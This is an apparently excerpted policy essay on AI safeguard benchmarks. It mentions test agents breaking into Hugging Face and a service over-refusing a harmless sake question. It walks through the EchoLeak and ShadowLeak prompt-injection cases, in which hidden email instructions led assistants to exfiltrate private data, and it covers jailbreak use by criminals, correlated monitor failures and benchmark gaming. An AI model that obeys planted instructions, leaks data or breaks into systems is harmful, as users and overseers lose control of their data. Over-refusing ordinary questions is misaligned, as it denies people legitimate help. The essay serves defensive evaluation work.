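In 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot could then retrieve private data and leak it in an outgoing request, without the victim clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

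Benchmarks of the time covered only part of the EchoLeak attack. AgentDojo put malicious instructions in emails, and InjecAgent included attacks that steal data. But they check only a tool call or a simulated office, while EchoLeak also needed a way to get data out of Microsoft's real product. A model could have done well on both benchmarks and still leaked data through Copilot.

The type of attack wasn't new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with private data leaving the company, but the victim had to click a link. Benchmark designers could have used that case to build a test of whole products before anyone found EchoLeak.

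ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible instructions could make the agent collect private data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

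AgentDojo again covered the malicious email, and WASP covered agents that browse the web, but ShadowLeak needed both a private inbox and access to outside websites. Users were also unlikely to notice the attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier agent benchmarks with their own and found that none of the eight required an attack to stay hidden from the user. Even a benchmark with all of these features would probably have missed the company's monitoring failure, which is part of d in the formula.

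Researchers found both flaws, so neither case shows how often criminals try such attacks. Criminals do seem to use jailbreaks, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. They add that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. These accounts are second-hand and leave out which models the attackers used and how much the answers helped.

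Benchmarks do include requests like these. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark has a category for violent crime, and FAR.AI tests requests about explosives. FAR.AI found Grok and Gemini much easier to break on explosives than on biology. Gleave attributes this to developers having started with biology, where they had concentrated their voluntary commitments and where dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones. If the reports about Boko Haram are accurate, attackers are already seeking help in one of the less protected domains.

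### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

Some organisations want scores to be a formal part of decisions about AI models. MLCommons links its jailbreak results to the records that companies keep under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. FAR.AI has proposed making its minimum standard a condition for government purchases.

The most detailed proposal concerns biological misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The first two would make companies' results comparable. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, give separate results for each category of biological risk, and report how often they block harmless requests. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model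 performs afterwards, which would reveal any jailbreak tax.

The third recommendation would judge each major version of a product separately, since a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. In the formula, p would then describe a particular product. The fourth would make requirements stricter as models become more useful for biological misuse, and the fifth would have developers explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The last two cover access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions for them.

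SecureBio has built the kind of benchmark that GovAI asks for. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer safe ones. Answering safe requests matters because most people who ask models about biology have legitimate reasons. Gleave says that when he once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model.

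GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover safeguards on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine these into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a product is protected well enough against a given type of attacker. This would bring the standard closer to measuring risk, but it would bring back the problem of how to weight each safeguard. A product with excellent monitoring and weak refusals might get the same level as one with the reverse, even though monitoring may do little against an attacker who needs only one answer.

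### Setting a threshold

A buyer can use the formula to work out what ASR is acceptable. If the company in the earlier example can tolerate $10,000 of expected harm a year, the highest acceptable chance of a breach is:

p = tolerable harm / (N × r × d × L)

For assistant A, the ASR limit is 10,000 / (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 5,000), or 0.2%. For assistant B, which has tighter permissions, it is 5%. A single 1% limit would be too lenient for A and needlessly strict for B. Neither assistant meets its own limit, but the company could make A acceptable by giving it B's permissions, without retraining the model.

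The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a government requires an ASR below 1% on 300 independent attacks, so a model passes with two breaches or fewer. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 19% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 6% of the time. If the developer of the second model could retest it with new attacks, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A purchasing rule should therefore limit the number of retakes and count the failed ones.

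### Combining tests with monitoring and access limits

For the most dangerous uses, a single threshold is rarely enough. A developer can instead make a safety argument, which explains why the product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. A benchmark score would then support only one step of the argument.

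The calculation behind such an argument can go wrong if the safeguards fail on the same attacks. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the monitor misses half of the attacks that get past the filter, 5% get past both. Testers should therefore measure each safeguard on the attacks that got past the previous ones. Gleave warns that developers can make this problem worse by relying on several monitors that read the same signals inside the model.

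Access limits and monitoring need testing too. Developers may count on bans to stop repeated attempts, but Gleave says resellers make new accounts cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make accounts more expensive to replace without requiring proof of identity. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Because this happened during a test with some safeguards removed, it doesn't show how well OpenAI monitors its customers, but it's a good reason to ask for evidence that a developer's monitoring works.

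### Training to pass

The main objection to thresholds is that developers will train models to pass the test without making them much safer. A badly designed score makes this easy. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

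F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the model that labels everything unsafe only 0.5. In biology, the equivalent strategy is to refuse every question, which GovAI's requirement to report blocked harmless requests would reveal.

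FAR.AI replies that developers should train against a minimum standard. If a cheap automated search can find a weakness, the developer can run the same search and fix it, and Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of attacks to do this. Such training is reasonable for attacks that criminals can already find online. But a developer might meet the standard by teaching its filters to recognise FAR.AI's 23 core strategies, which would give no protection against a new strategy.

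Others try to keep developers from seeing the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* publishes its methods and results but releases material that could help attackers only to independent reviewers. This has the usual drawbacks of a secret test.

GovAI's approach of reassessing safeguards after new findings may be the most useful reply, because a developer that trained only for the test could lose its approval once someone broke the model another way. Governments may already act on such findings. An alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US to cut off access to Fable 5. But reassessment works only if decision-makers hear about new jailbreaks, and the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic use can prevent that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those agreements to let researchers notify governments. A government could go further and require developers to report serious jailbreaks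 as a condition of buying their models.
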